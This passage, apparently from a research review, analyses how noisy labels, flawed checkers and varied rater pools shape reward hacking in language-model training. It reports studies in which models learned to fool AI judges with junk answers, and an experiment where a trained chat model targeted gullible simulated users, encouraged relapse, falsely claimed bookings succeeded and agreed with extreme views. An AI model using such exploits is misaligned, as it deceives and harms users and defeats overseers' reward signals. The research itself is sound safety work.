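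This comparison does not completely rule out variety within a pool as a cause of overoptimization. The pool without flips did not cause a fall, but its variance was only 0.26, well below the human figure, and 17.5% flips did not cause a fall either. A pool whose members disagreed more might have caused one.

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge models trained on simulated labels. The model's win rate was 44% before this training and 43% after PPO on the noisy simulated labels, even though the researchers chose the training step that had done best in simulation. PPO on the consistent GPT-4 labels raised it to 50%. Noise may not explain the whole seven-point gap, because eight of the 13 simulated annotators used weaker models than GPT-4. PPO on human labels, which were also noisy, reached 55%, but those labels had the advantage of coming from the same kind of people who did the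 judging.

### How a flipped label becomes a fixed error

Because developers usually collect the labels only once, any slip that the reward model learns stays there throughout optimization.

Random labelling errors do the most damage to features that are rare in the data. Suppose ending an answer with a proverb always makes it worse, and only five comparisons in the dataset include such an answer. With perfect labels, the answer with the proverb loses all five. If a quarter of labels are flipped at random, it has a 10% chance of winning at least three, and the reward model may then learn to reward proverbs. That chance is 4% at a flip rate of 17.5% and 24% at a flip rate of 35%. If 25 comparisons included a proverb, the chance of it winning most of them would be only 0.3% at a flip rate of 25%. Real reward models don't simply count wins, because they also learn from similar responses. But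 a language has so many rare features that a reward model will probably get some of them wrong.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the same process, in which reward models memorize wrong patterns and the policy then exploits them. It adds that real noise is uneven because raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

Ordinary tests of a reward model can miss these faults. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, when trained on clean labels, and 75.7% when half of the training labels were replaced with arbitrary ones. For a choice between two responses, replacing half of the labels with coin tosses is equivalent to flipping a quarter of them, and Dubois and colleagues produced their flips this way. A reward model trained with this much noise therefore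 still ranks most ordinary pairs correctly. But optimization selects the highest-scoring response among many, and such responses are especially likely to have been scored too high.

### Frozen and fresh noise

Noise is frozen if the same response gets the same wrong score every time, and fresh if each scoring has a new chance of error. The two kinds affect best-of-n differently even when errors are equally common.

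Suppose that 895 of every 1,000 responses a policy writes are ordinary, with a true quality of 5. Another 100 are good, with a quality of 8, and the other five end in a proverb and have a quality of 2. With frozen noise, the reward model scores every response correctly except those with proverbs, which it always gives a 10. With fresh noise, a different rater scores each response and has a one-in-200 chance of giving it a 10 by mistake, whatever it says. In both cases, about one score in 200 is an error. The average true quality of the winning response is:

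| Responses to choose from | Frozen noise | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 1,024 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

With frozen noise, a set of 16 responses usually contains a good one and has only an 8% chance of containing a proverb. A set of 1,024 almost certainly contains a proverb, which wins. Quality therefore rises and then falls as the set grows, as AlpacaFarm showed. With fresh noise, a set of 1,024 almost certainly contains a few responses that are scored too high by chance, but these are a random sample of the policy's responses, so the winner is on average as good as an unselected response. Scoring the winner again would usually reveal the mistake, whereas the reward model would give the proverb another 10.

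Over many rounds of training, fresh noise does even less harm. Good responses score 8.01 on average, ordinary ones 5.03 and proverbs 2.04, which is still the right order. Reinforcement learning follows these averages, so it still moves towards good responses, though more slowly than without noise, whereas with frozen noise it moves towards proverbs.

The comparison with randomized defences fails here because label noise is drawn before optimization starts, not at every query. The policy is then optimized against a fixed scorer that has more errors than one trained on clean labels. Similarly, diffusion purification was easier to fool when it used one fixed noise pattern instead of fresh noise.

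The developer may not notice these faults during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that a developer's observations while training against a fixed, imperfect checker are generally not enough to detect the wrong answers the checker accepts.

### More labels, less noise or less optimization

Frozen noise has less effect as the dataset grows, because more comparisons cover each feature. Aouad and colleagues prove this for a simple case where each response is compared once with every other. If a developer picks the response with the largest share of wins, that choice gets closer to the best response, on average, as the number of responses grows. Their experiments also used frozen noise, with each label drawn once and kept, and gains still grew with the amount of data.

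Dubois and colleagues saw overoptimization in AlpacaFarm when they flipped a quarter of the labels. Aouad and colleagues' noise reversed a third, but it was less harmful because the Bradley-Terry formula mostly reverses close comparisons, where a mistake matters little. AlpacaFarm's flips affected clear comparisons just as often. Aouad and colleagues also used up to 300,000 comparisons, 30 times AlpacaFarm's 10,000.

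Such errors can also arise without noise. Gao and colleagues saw gold scores rise and then fall even though, according to Aouad and colleagues, the labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score. A limited dataset leaves a reward model with gaps even if every label is right. So although AlpacaFarm reported no fall with its consistent annotator, that may only mean its reward model was good enough for the amount of optimization tested. The test also could not reveal GPT-4's own errors, because GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the final verdicts.

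Noise can also lower gold scores without making them visibly fall during training. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), 15% of the reward model's training data had flawed labels, less than the lowest flip rate at which AlpacaFarm showed overoptimization. The flawed labels lowered the gold scores of every training method tested, including the paper's own, though that method still avoided overoptimization better than the others.

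A developer with unreliable labels can also optimize less. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. A small language model compared a larger model's answers to maths problems, and often chose wrongly. With perfect comparisons, DPO worked better as the penalty for moving away from the starting model got weaker. With the small model's comparisons, DPO improved the policy only when the penalty was strong, which kept the policy too close to the starting model to correct many mistakes.

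Ye and colleagues point out that the small model's errors were probably systematic, so this is not a test of random noise alone. They also gave human raters only 30 to 60 seconds per comparison. Trained on these comparisons, DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly and then levelled off, which may have been overoptimization. Overall, though, the results looked more like those with reliable comparisons, perhaps because people could still judge responses to these everyday instructions in a hurry.

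### Tests with checkable answers

Researchers can study noisy rewards more precisely on problems whose answers a computer can check, because correctness serves as the gold score. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on long decimal sums and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Each question appeared only once in training, so the random errors were always fresh. These are some of the final accuracies:

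| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The consistent errors did far more damage than the random ones, although few responses contained the keywords at first. The two keywords had different effects because of the text that accompanied them. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the sum, usually correctly, but one that learned to write "python" produced computer code and then made up its output.

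Egashira and colleagues also tested keyword errors that occurred only some of the time. When the checker accepted wrong "python" responses 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not learn the trick, and accuracy rose almost as it did with a perfect checker. The trick then earns less reward on average than an honest answer that is usually right. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing frozen and fresh noise, because the rule stayed the same and only its consistency changed. But lower consistency also reduced the trick's average reward, so freshness alone does not explain the improvement.

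Researchers disagree about whether fresh noise lowers final accuracy or only delays learning. Egashira and colleagues conclude that moderate random noise mainly delays learning, but OLMo3-7B still finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Training stopped after 500 steps, so the results don't show whether the model would have caught up.

El Mansouri and colleagues found lasting losses in accuracy that grew with the error rate. Their small Qwen model scored 74.3% on school maths problems when trained with clean rewards, 71.1% when 5% of wrong answers passed and 15% of right answers failed, and 48.4% when those rates were 40% and 50%. Under their theory, accuracy should still stay above the starting model's as long as the two error rates add up to less than one, but this isn't guaranteed for frozen errors.

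*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reconciles these results by concluding that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty constrains the policy. Part of the accuracy loss that El Mansouri and colleagues found may also come from leaving out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about six points.

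### Wrong answer keys

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested errors that stay the same throughout training. Its researchers replaced the answer keys of maths problems with wrong answers the model had written, then trained the model on them for three rounds. Accuracy on MATH-500, a common maths test, was nine points lower than with correct keys, and no better than when the model was rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong keys, because the model already tended to make those mistakes.

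Earlier work had found that wrong answer keys were nearly harmless. The new paper attributes this finding to mislabeled data, since at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. Some problems had several correct answers, and in other cases the checker failed to recognize the correct answer written in a different form.

In the paper, ordinary human mistakes caused similar damage. Researchers checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the corrected set were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the original set.

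Lv and colleagues, in a study that Gupta and Joshi review, reached a more hopeful conclusion. A Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. *Noisy Data is Destructive* argues that such random flips are unrealistic, because a checker with a wrong key makes the same mistake every time. Unlike the flips, the wrong keys also rewarded mistakes that the model already favoured. But this cannot be the only reason that fixed errors do harm. When the researchers used random whole numbers as keys, which a model could hardly have favoured in advance, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model.

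Errors that occur together can do less harm than independent ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which flipping the rewards of all the responses to up to 15% of questions lowered reward by less than two points. Flipping the rewards of only 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that training compares the responses to the same question with each other. If all eight responses to a question are right, flipping every reward leaves them equal, and the model learns nothing from that question. Flipping just one reward teaches the model to avoid a correct response. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends more on whether the model can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs.

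The two papers also differ on whether a statistical correction for noise helps. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated how often two existing reward models made mistakes and adjusted the rewards accordingly, which raised accuracy on maths problems by 2.3 to 6.7 points. *Noisy Data is Destructive* tried a similar correction with the exact error rates and found no consistent benefit. Both results make sense if the correction mainly weakens the effect of the KL penalty. The correction uses only overall error rates, so it cannot identify which answer keys are wrong.

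## Differences between raters as smoothing of the reward

Random flips weaken every preference, but differences between raters can weaken some more than others. If an exploit works on only one rater, the other raters' scores dilute its effect, whereas an exploit that works on nearly everybody keeps most of its advantage. A varied pool of raters might therefore filter out brittle exploits, which work only on a narrow range of raters or wordings. Randomized smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input, works similarly and has a proof of robustness.

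### How added noise gives a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far an attacker must move the input to change the result of the vote. With two classes, if the classifier gives the leading answer on a share p of the noisy copies, the answer stays the same within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random noise in each number of the input. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

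If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat", R is 0.64. An attacker could then change 1,000 pixels by 5 colour steps each, and the label would still be "cat".

Among all classifiers that answer "cat" 90% of the time, the proof shows that the one whose answer is easiest to change has a straight boundary. If the attacker moves the photograph a distance d towards that boundary, the share of "cat" answers falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this share reaches 50% at d = 0.64. Beyond that distance this classifier changes its answer, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

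More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a distance of 0.5 was right on 67% of unattacked images and provably right on 49% under attack. The best classifier for a distance of 3 used four times as much noise, and the figures fell to 44% and 12%.

A related result, which Cohen and colleagues cite, covers any score between 0 and 1. Smoothing turns a sudden jump in the score into a slope, so an attacker must move the input by at least 2.56σ to raise the smoothed score from 10% to 90%. An average approval rate is such a score, so the result could apply to raters if their differences act like noise on the response.

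### Which differences smooth the reward

Smoothing mixes each input's score with the scores of similar inputs, whereas random flips only shrink every gap in approval by the same factor. After random flips, an exploit that stood out from similar responses is still a peak, lower but just as narrow.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies randomized smoothing to training labels. The resulting guarantee covers an attacker who flips some of those labels, but not one who alters the input.

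Raters smooth the reward if they differ in what they react to. For example, each rater might prefer a certain number of compliments, with fewer having no effect and more putting the rater off. If Ben prefers one more compliment than Ana, an answer with three compliments affects him as an answer with two affects her. Averaging many raters' reactions to one answer is then the same as averaging one rater's reactions to many similar answers. If the preferred numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, this averaging is the smoothing that Cohen and colleagues studied, with σ = s.

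Now let the exploit work on a rater only if the amount of flattery lies within w of what that rater prefers. If the policy aims at the average rater, the exploit works on a share 2Φ(w/s) − 1 of the pool:

| Width w | Share of raters on whom the exploit works |
|---|---|
| 0.1s | 8% |
| 0.5s | 38% |
| s | 68% |
| 2s | 95% |

The narrowest exploit earns 8% of the bonus a susceptible rater would give it, while the broadest earns 95%. An exploit works on fewer raters if it has to suit each of them in several unrelated ways. If it must come within s of a rater's taste in each of flattery, length, tone, formatting and humour, it works on 0.68⁵ of raters, or about 15%.

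The variation doesn't have to be stable to smooth the average. A rater whose tolerance for flattery changes with mood also smooths it, even though mood is a kind of noise. But some stable differences have no smoothing effect. A rater who marks every response one point lower than everyone else doesn't change any comparison between responses. Variation smooths the average when it shifts which responses a rater reacts to, but not when it only changes the label afterwards.

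Raters also smooth the reward only for features they judge differently. If they all trust a confident tone equally, s is zero for that feature and the exploit keeps its full effect.

### A smoother reward is easier to climb

Smoothing lowers narrow peaks by spreading them out, and it spreads out the edges of broad peaks too. In the flattery example, the policy may start some distance from the average rater's preferred amount. This table gives the approval that the exploit earns there, from one average rater and from a varied pool:

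| Distance from the average preference | Narrow (w = 0.1s), one rater | Narrow, varied pool | Broad (w = 2s), one rater | Broad, varied pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8% | 100% | 95% |
| s | 0% | 5% | 100% | 84% |
| 3s | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 16% |

A policy that starts at a distance of 3s gets no reward from the single rater, and small changes in flattery don't help. In the varied pool, the broad exploit works on 16% of raters at that distance, and more of them approve with every step towards the average. Training can follow this increase until 95% of raters approve. Variety among raters may therefore help training find broad exploits sooner.

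How soon training finds an exploit depends on how often the policy tries it and how often it works. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems with one of seven AI judges as the only reward. They first fine-tuned the model to give occasional junk answers of 14 kinds, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before each run, they multiplied the rate at which the model gave each junk answer by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the first exploit was the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploit in only six of those runs.

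The time until an exploit took hold was roughly inversely proportional to this product. In a varied pool, the acceptance rate is the average over raters. By this rule, an exploit that works on 8% of raters would need about 12 times as long to take hold as it would with a judge who always accepts it, while one that works on 95% would need hardly any longer. In six runs, the model later found a second exploit, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. If the same happens with a pool, training would tend to move from exploits that work on fewer raters to ones that work on more. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, because they used a single judge in each run.

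The judges differed greatly. One accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, while the model that judge was built from accepted it on 13%. A third judge accepted it on 85%, and a fourth almost never did. If a developer picked one of these four at random for each response, the bracket would pass about 40% of the time. That is less than half its rate with the judge that accepted it most often, but still enough to make the bracket worth learning if the problems are hard.

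Adding noise to the reward can also speed up training, although it doesn't lower any peaks in the expected reward. In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for correct answers and added random noise that averaged zero. This left the expected reward of each answer unchanged, but on average GRPO needed only about a tenth of the steps to perform about as well as it did without the noise. The researchers suggest that the noise keeps the policy exploring when all the answers in a group earn the same reward and it would otherwise learn nothing from them. Their rewards came from rules that checked the answers. With a flawed reward, the same exploration might also uncover exploits.

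### Training has no fixed radius

Randomized smoothing guarantees robustness only within a small radius of the original input, but a policy can change its answers completely. If adding three compliments no longer raises the reward, the policy can add twenty, or invent a citation. There is also no agreed measure of distance between answers that would make such a radius meaningful.

A KL penalty instead limits how far training moves the probabilities of responses from those of the starting policy. If the starting policy produces a response once in a million times, making that response certain gives a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 14. The divergence is the same whether the response differs from the usual one by a single word or in every word.

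Smoothing protects wrong answers as well as right ones. If 90% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph come out as "dog", the guarantee applies to "dog". In the same way, a pool of raters that broadly approves of the confident but wrong tax answer will still approve of it if the wording changes a little.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapted the idea to language-model training, but their guarantee covers changes to the reward model instead of changes to the response. They calculate how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change before a response that scored above its group's mean scored below it, or the reverse:

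Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

A is the response's score minus the group's mean, h is the list of features that the last layer combines into a score, and h̄ is the group's average list. Δ is small if a response scores only slightly above the group's mean even though its features are very different from the group's average. The method reduces the influence of such responses on training, and sometimes reverses it.

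On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, summaries from the new method beat human-written ones 60.0% of the time, according to a gold reward model, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training. But when the KL penalty was very small, true quality collapsed with both methods. The guarantee covers only the direction in which one response pushes the policy at one step, not the combined effect of thousands of steps.

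Exploits that fool nearly every rater would also pass this test. If each rater resembles a slightly different reward model, a large Δ means that most raters would score the response above its group's mean, which is true of both good responses and these exploits.

### Flat maxima and accurate rewards

The nearest experimental evidence for filtering comes from a method that changes the training and leaves the reward alone. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy score. An AI judge might accept a wrong answer only with one odd kind of formatting, for instance. They therefore train the policy to maximize

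J − γ ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy score, ∇J is its gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's parameters hardly change the score.

The argument for why this helps is that the penalty favours policies at flat maxima, which rarely produce two very similar responses with very different proxy scores. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, any such pair reveals an error in the proxy. For example, if the true scores of two responses differ by at most 0.5, raters should prefer the better one at most 62% of the time, but a reward model that scores them more than two points apart predicts over 88%. A policy that avoids such pairs therefore stays where the reward model makes fewer errors of this kind.

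The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space, that the policy scatters them normally around a mean, and that the proxy score is itself fairly smooth. Text consists of separate words, and changing one digit can make a correct maths answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems, so their case rests mainly on experiments. They trained Qwen2.5 models with each kind of penalty:

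| Test | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School maths, AI judge as reward | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| School maths, AI judge as reward | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| School maths, answers checked by rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

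The maths figures are true accuracies. Without a penalty, the smallest model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. As it did, the judge's scores rose sharply, accuracy fell, and the gradient grew. The AlpacaFarm results are weaker evidence, because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the outcome.

Ackermann and colleagues also found that flatness and accuracy changed together during training. In a summarization test, they periodically reset the KL penalty so that it measured movement from the current policy instead of the original one. After each reset, the gradient jumped, then shrank as the score levelled off, and the reward model's error shrank with it. With resets, a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the ordinary penalty. Weakening the ordinary penalty did not match this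 result.

These results support the idea that many exploits occupy narrow peaks. They don't test the effect of variety among raters, since each run used only one judge, reward model or set of rules.

Attackers also look for flat maxima, but for the opposite purpose. An attacker who can't examine the target classifier has to build the adversarial example on another model and hope it transfers. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) penalizes the gradient around the altered image, much as Ackermann and colleagues penalize the policy's gradient, and the resulting images fool more models. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) found a very strong correlation between flatness and success on other models across nine attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation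 with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that flatness alone isn't enough, because the attack must also remain strong.

An exploit on a flat maximum is therefore likely to be broad. The gradient penalty would not remove it, and might lead training towards it. Ackermann and colleagues mention this danger, though they did not see it happen. Training has also exploited a panel of judges whose averaged reward was smoother, so smoothness has not always been enough in practice.

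### Are the exploits that training finds broad or narrow?

One can test this by training a policy against one judge and showing the results to others. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions, with an AI judge marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and asked three stronger judges from different companies about them. This table gives the share that all three rejected:

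| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the policy's gains late in training convinced none of the other three judges. This suggests narrow exploits, but the other judges were also more capable, so an exploit that fools every weak judge and no strong one would give the same figures. The measure also misses the broadest exploits, because it counts a gain as acceptable if it convinces even one of the three. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar measure with one stronger judge.

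Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, compared judges of similar size, which makes differences in skill less of a problem. They trained two models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. Much of what the models had learned about getting wrong answers accepted was therefore specific to one judge.

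These narrow exploits were mostly wrong answers the model had memorized for particular questions. On new questions the difference was only three points, so about 9% of the effect carried over. For wrong answers that all the judges accepted, 26% carried over. When the researchers built a grader that rewarded long wrong answers, 67% carried over. Exploits that depend on a visible pattern, such as length, spread to new questions much more easily than those that depend on one judge's mistake about one answer.

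Both studies trained the policy on one judge at a time in these comparisons. To test the smoothing argument directly, researchers would have to train one policy on a varied pool of raters and another on a single rater, then compare how many unfamiliar raters each policy's exploits fool. No one appears to have run this test with human raters.

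## Exploits that fool only some raters

Training can reward an exploit even if most raters see through it. It does so if the exploit earns more approval, averaged over all raters, including those it doesn't fool, than the honest answer the policy would otherwise give.

### The break-even share

Suppose a policy can add an invented citation to its answer. Raters approve of an honest answer with probability a. The citation impresses susceptible raters, who approve of the answer with probability g, while the other raters approve with probability b. If the susceptible share is s, the exploit's average approval is

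s·g + (1 − s)·b

which is higher than a when

s > (a − b) / (g − b)

With a = 0.6 and g = 0.95, the break-even share depends on how the other raters react:

| Raters who aren't impressed | Their approval, b | Susceptible share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the source and find that it doesn't exist | 0.2 | More than 53% |
| Find the citation slightly annoying | 0.5 | More than 22% |
| Don't notice the citation | 0.6 | Any |

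Raters who don't notice a misleading citation don't discourage it, so the model is rewarded for it even if it impresses few people. Raters who check the citation protect the training signal only if they make up nearly half of the pool.

An exploit that fools only some raters adds its average effect across all raters to the shared error. If it raises approval by 35 percentage points among 30% of raters and has no effect on the rest, averaging reduces the effect to 10.5 points but doesn't remove it. The differences from that average, +24.5 points for susceptible raters and −10.5 for the others, cancel out.

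The break-even share also rises as the policy gets better at answering honestly. If honest answers earned 0.8 instead of 0.6, the slightly annoying citation would need to impress 67% of raters. On a hard question where honest answers earn only 0.3, even a citation that the other raters punish (b = 0.2) earns more than an honest answer once it impresses more than 13% of raters.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty when they trained a model against AI judges. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the maths problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs the model learned an exploit on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Early in training, the most easily fooled judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. On easy problems, a junk answer therefore had to compete with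 many correct ones in its group.

### Which exploit training finds first

An exploit that would earn reward has no effect if the policy never tries it. Lyu and colleagues therefore predicted which exploit would appear first by multiplying how often the policy produced each one by how often the judge accepted it.

They tested this rule further in six runs by teaching the model only two junk answers, one that it produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The answer with the higher product of these two rates won every time. In four runs, the more frequent answer won because the model produced it about four to six times as often as the other. In the other two, the rarer answer won because the judge accepted it three times as often.

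The rule failed once, in a run where the researchers had blocked the strongest exploit. The judge accepted the predicted replacement on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall. The replacement therefore had only a slight advantage over the policy's average response, and it never became common.

The rule can be applied to a pool of raters by replacing the judge's acceptance rate with the pool's average approval. Suppose the policy uses one exploit in 4% of its responses and another in 1%. The first impresses a third of raters and the second impresses 89%. Raters who are impressed approve at 0.95, and the rest approve at 0.5. The average approvals are then 0.65 and 0.90, and multiplying each by how often the policy uses the exploit gives 2.6% and 0.9%. Training would first find the exploit that fools fewer raters. The broader exploit could replace it later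 if the policy still sometimes tried the broader one.

Extending this from one judge to a pool of raters is an inference, because Lyu and colleagues measured the share of problems on which one judge accepts an answer, not the share of raters who accept it. A single judge may accept an exploit reliably on some problems and never on others, whereas a pool can give different verdicts on two identical responses to the same problem.

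The researchers also made exploits easier to find by first teaching the model to give junk answers. Before this preparation, only 19 of its 174,760 responses were of the kinds they studied, and training without it produced no exploitation in 300 steps. Flattery and false confidence are much closer to how language models ordinarily write, so a model is more likely to produce them.

### Majority votes

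If a developer keeps only the majority's choice on each pair of responses, and raters choose independently, an exploit wins this often against an honest answer:

| Raters who prefer the exploit | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 90% |

Majority voting suppresses exploits that fool a minority of raters and strengthens those that fool a majority. A reward model would score the exploit in the last row 0.85 points above the honest answer if trained on single labels, and 2.2 points above it if trained on nine-person votes. The fixed vote among classifiers had a similar threshold.

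Voting also overrules a minority of raters who are right. If only three raters in ten know enough about tax to reject a wrong answer, a majority vote of nine raters will approve it about nine times out of ten.

The threshold applies to the share of raters who end up approving, which can be much larger than the susceptible share. Suppose raters give a thumbs up or down to one response at a time, and the slightly annoying citation impresses 30% of them. Its average approval is 63.5%, against 60% for the honest answer. With nine-person majorities, these figures become 80% and 73%, which doubles the exploit's lead. Voting cannot reverse the order here either, because a majority is always more likely to approve the response with the higher average approval.

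A stricter rule keeps only the pairs on which all raters agree. With three raters, an exploit that 30% of raters prefer would win 7% of the pairs that remain, and one that 70% prefer would win 93%. The developer would throw away 63% of the pairs in both cases.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared strict and loose labelling for Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each pair of replies, three people judged which was more engaging. The researchers trained one reward model on only the pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one randomly chosen label for each. On test pairs with full agreement, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 70.9% and 71.0%, compared with 66.8% before this training.

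Single labels were therefore good enough to teach the reward model what most people like, as one would expect if random errors cancel out. The test is weak evidence about exploits that divide raters, because pairs on which all raters agree tend not to include them. On test pairs with one random label each, neither reward model's accuracy rose much above the 59% measured before training.

### When the policy can tell raters apart

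The calculations so far assume that the policy has no information about who will rate its response. If the conversation contains clues, the relevant s is the probability that this particular user is susceptible.

Suppose only 2% of users are susceptible, far below the break-even share of 22%, and that they ask for reassurance in 90% of their conversations, while other users do so in 5% of theirs. Then 27% of the users who ask for reassurance are susceptible, compared with only 0.2% of those who don't, so the policy does best by using the exploit on users who ask and answering the rest honestly. If the other users punished the exploit, the break-even share would rise to 53%, and the policy would need a more specific clue that appeared in fewer than 1.6% of the other users' conversations.

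Williams and colleagues also distinguish paid raters from users. A model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its response, so it cannot exploit that person's quirks and can learn only tricks that work on average across all the raters. Users, however, reveal information about themselves in what they write, and some chatbots also store facts about them from earlier conversations.

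*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a similar contrast. Propaganda and advertising have to appeal to many people, but a model that has learned one person's values and weaknesses can choose the argument most likely to work on that person. The paper supports personalization but lists this as one of the dangers.

Williams and colleagues note an important exception for paid raters, who may reveal themselves if they chat with the model before rating it. Some companies collect ratings this way. Nie and colleagues describe annotators who hold live conversations with a character and judge its replies after each turn. Prompts can also hint at who will rate the response if a developer assigns raters by subject. If accountants rate answers to tax questions and the general public rates everything else, the policy could learn to be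 careful only about tax.

### An experiment with simulated users

To test whether training would teach a model to find and use such clues, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labelled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only good and bad examples, not paired comparisons. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

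They used four settings:

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chats | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket or table, with a tool that always fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky choice, such as whether to start smoking | A good experience after making that choice | To leave out the dangers |
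| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

In the first experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice about risky choices. Within a few rounds of training, it began to give harmful replies, which then became more extreme. The same happened with three models from another family, Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

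Not every user would reward a therapist for recommending heroin, so in the therapy setting the researchers mixed susceptible users with others who gave better ratings to sensible advice. The model still targeted the susceptible users when they made up only the 2% mentioned earlier, and there was little sign that smaller groups would be safer. In one example, a man named Mateo asks for help with his temper in two conversations that differ only in his stored character traits. The model suggests exploring the causes of his anger when the notes describe him as independent, but when they describe him as gullible, it advises him to assert his dominance and says that his wife should be more submissive.

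The model could also learn to target susceptible users from a clue that did not describe their weakness. In a follow-up test, the only clue was that these users liked red instead of blue, and the model learned to target them even faster. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

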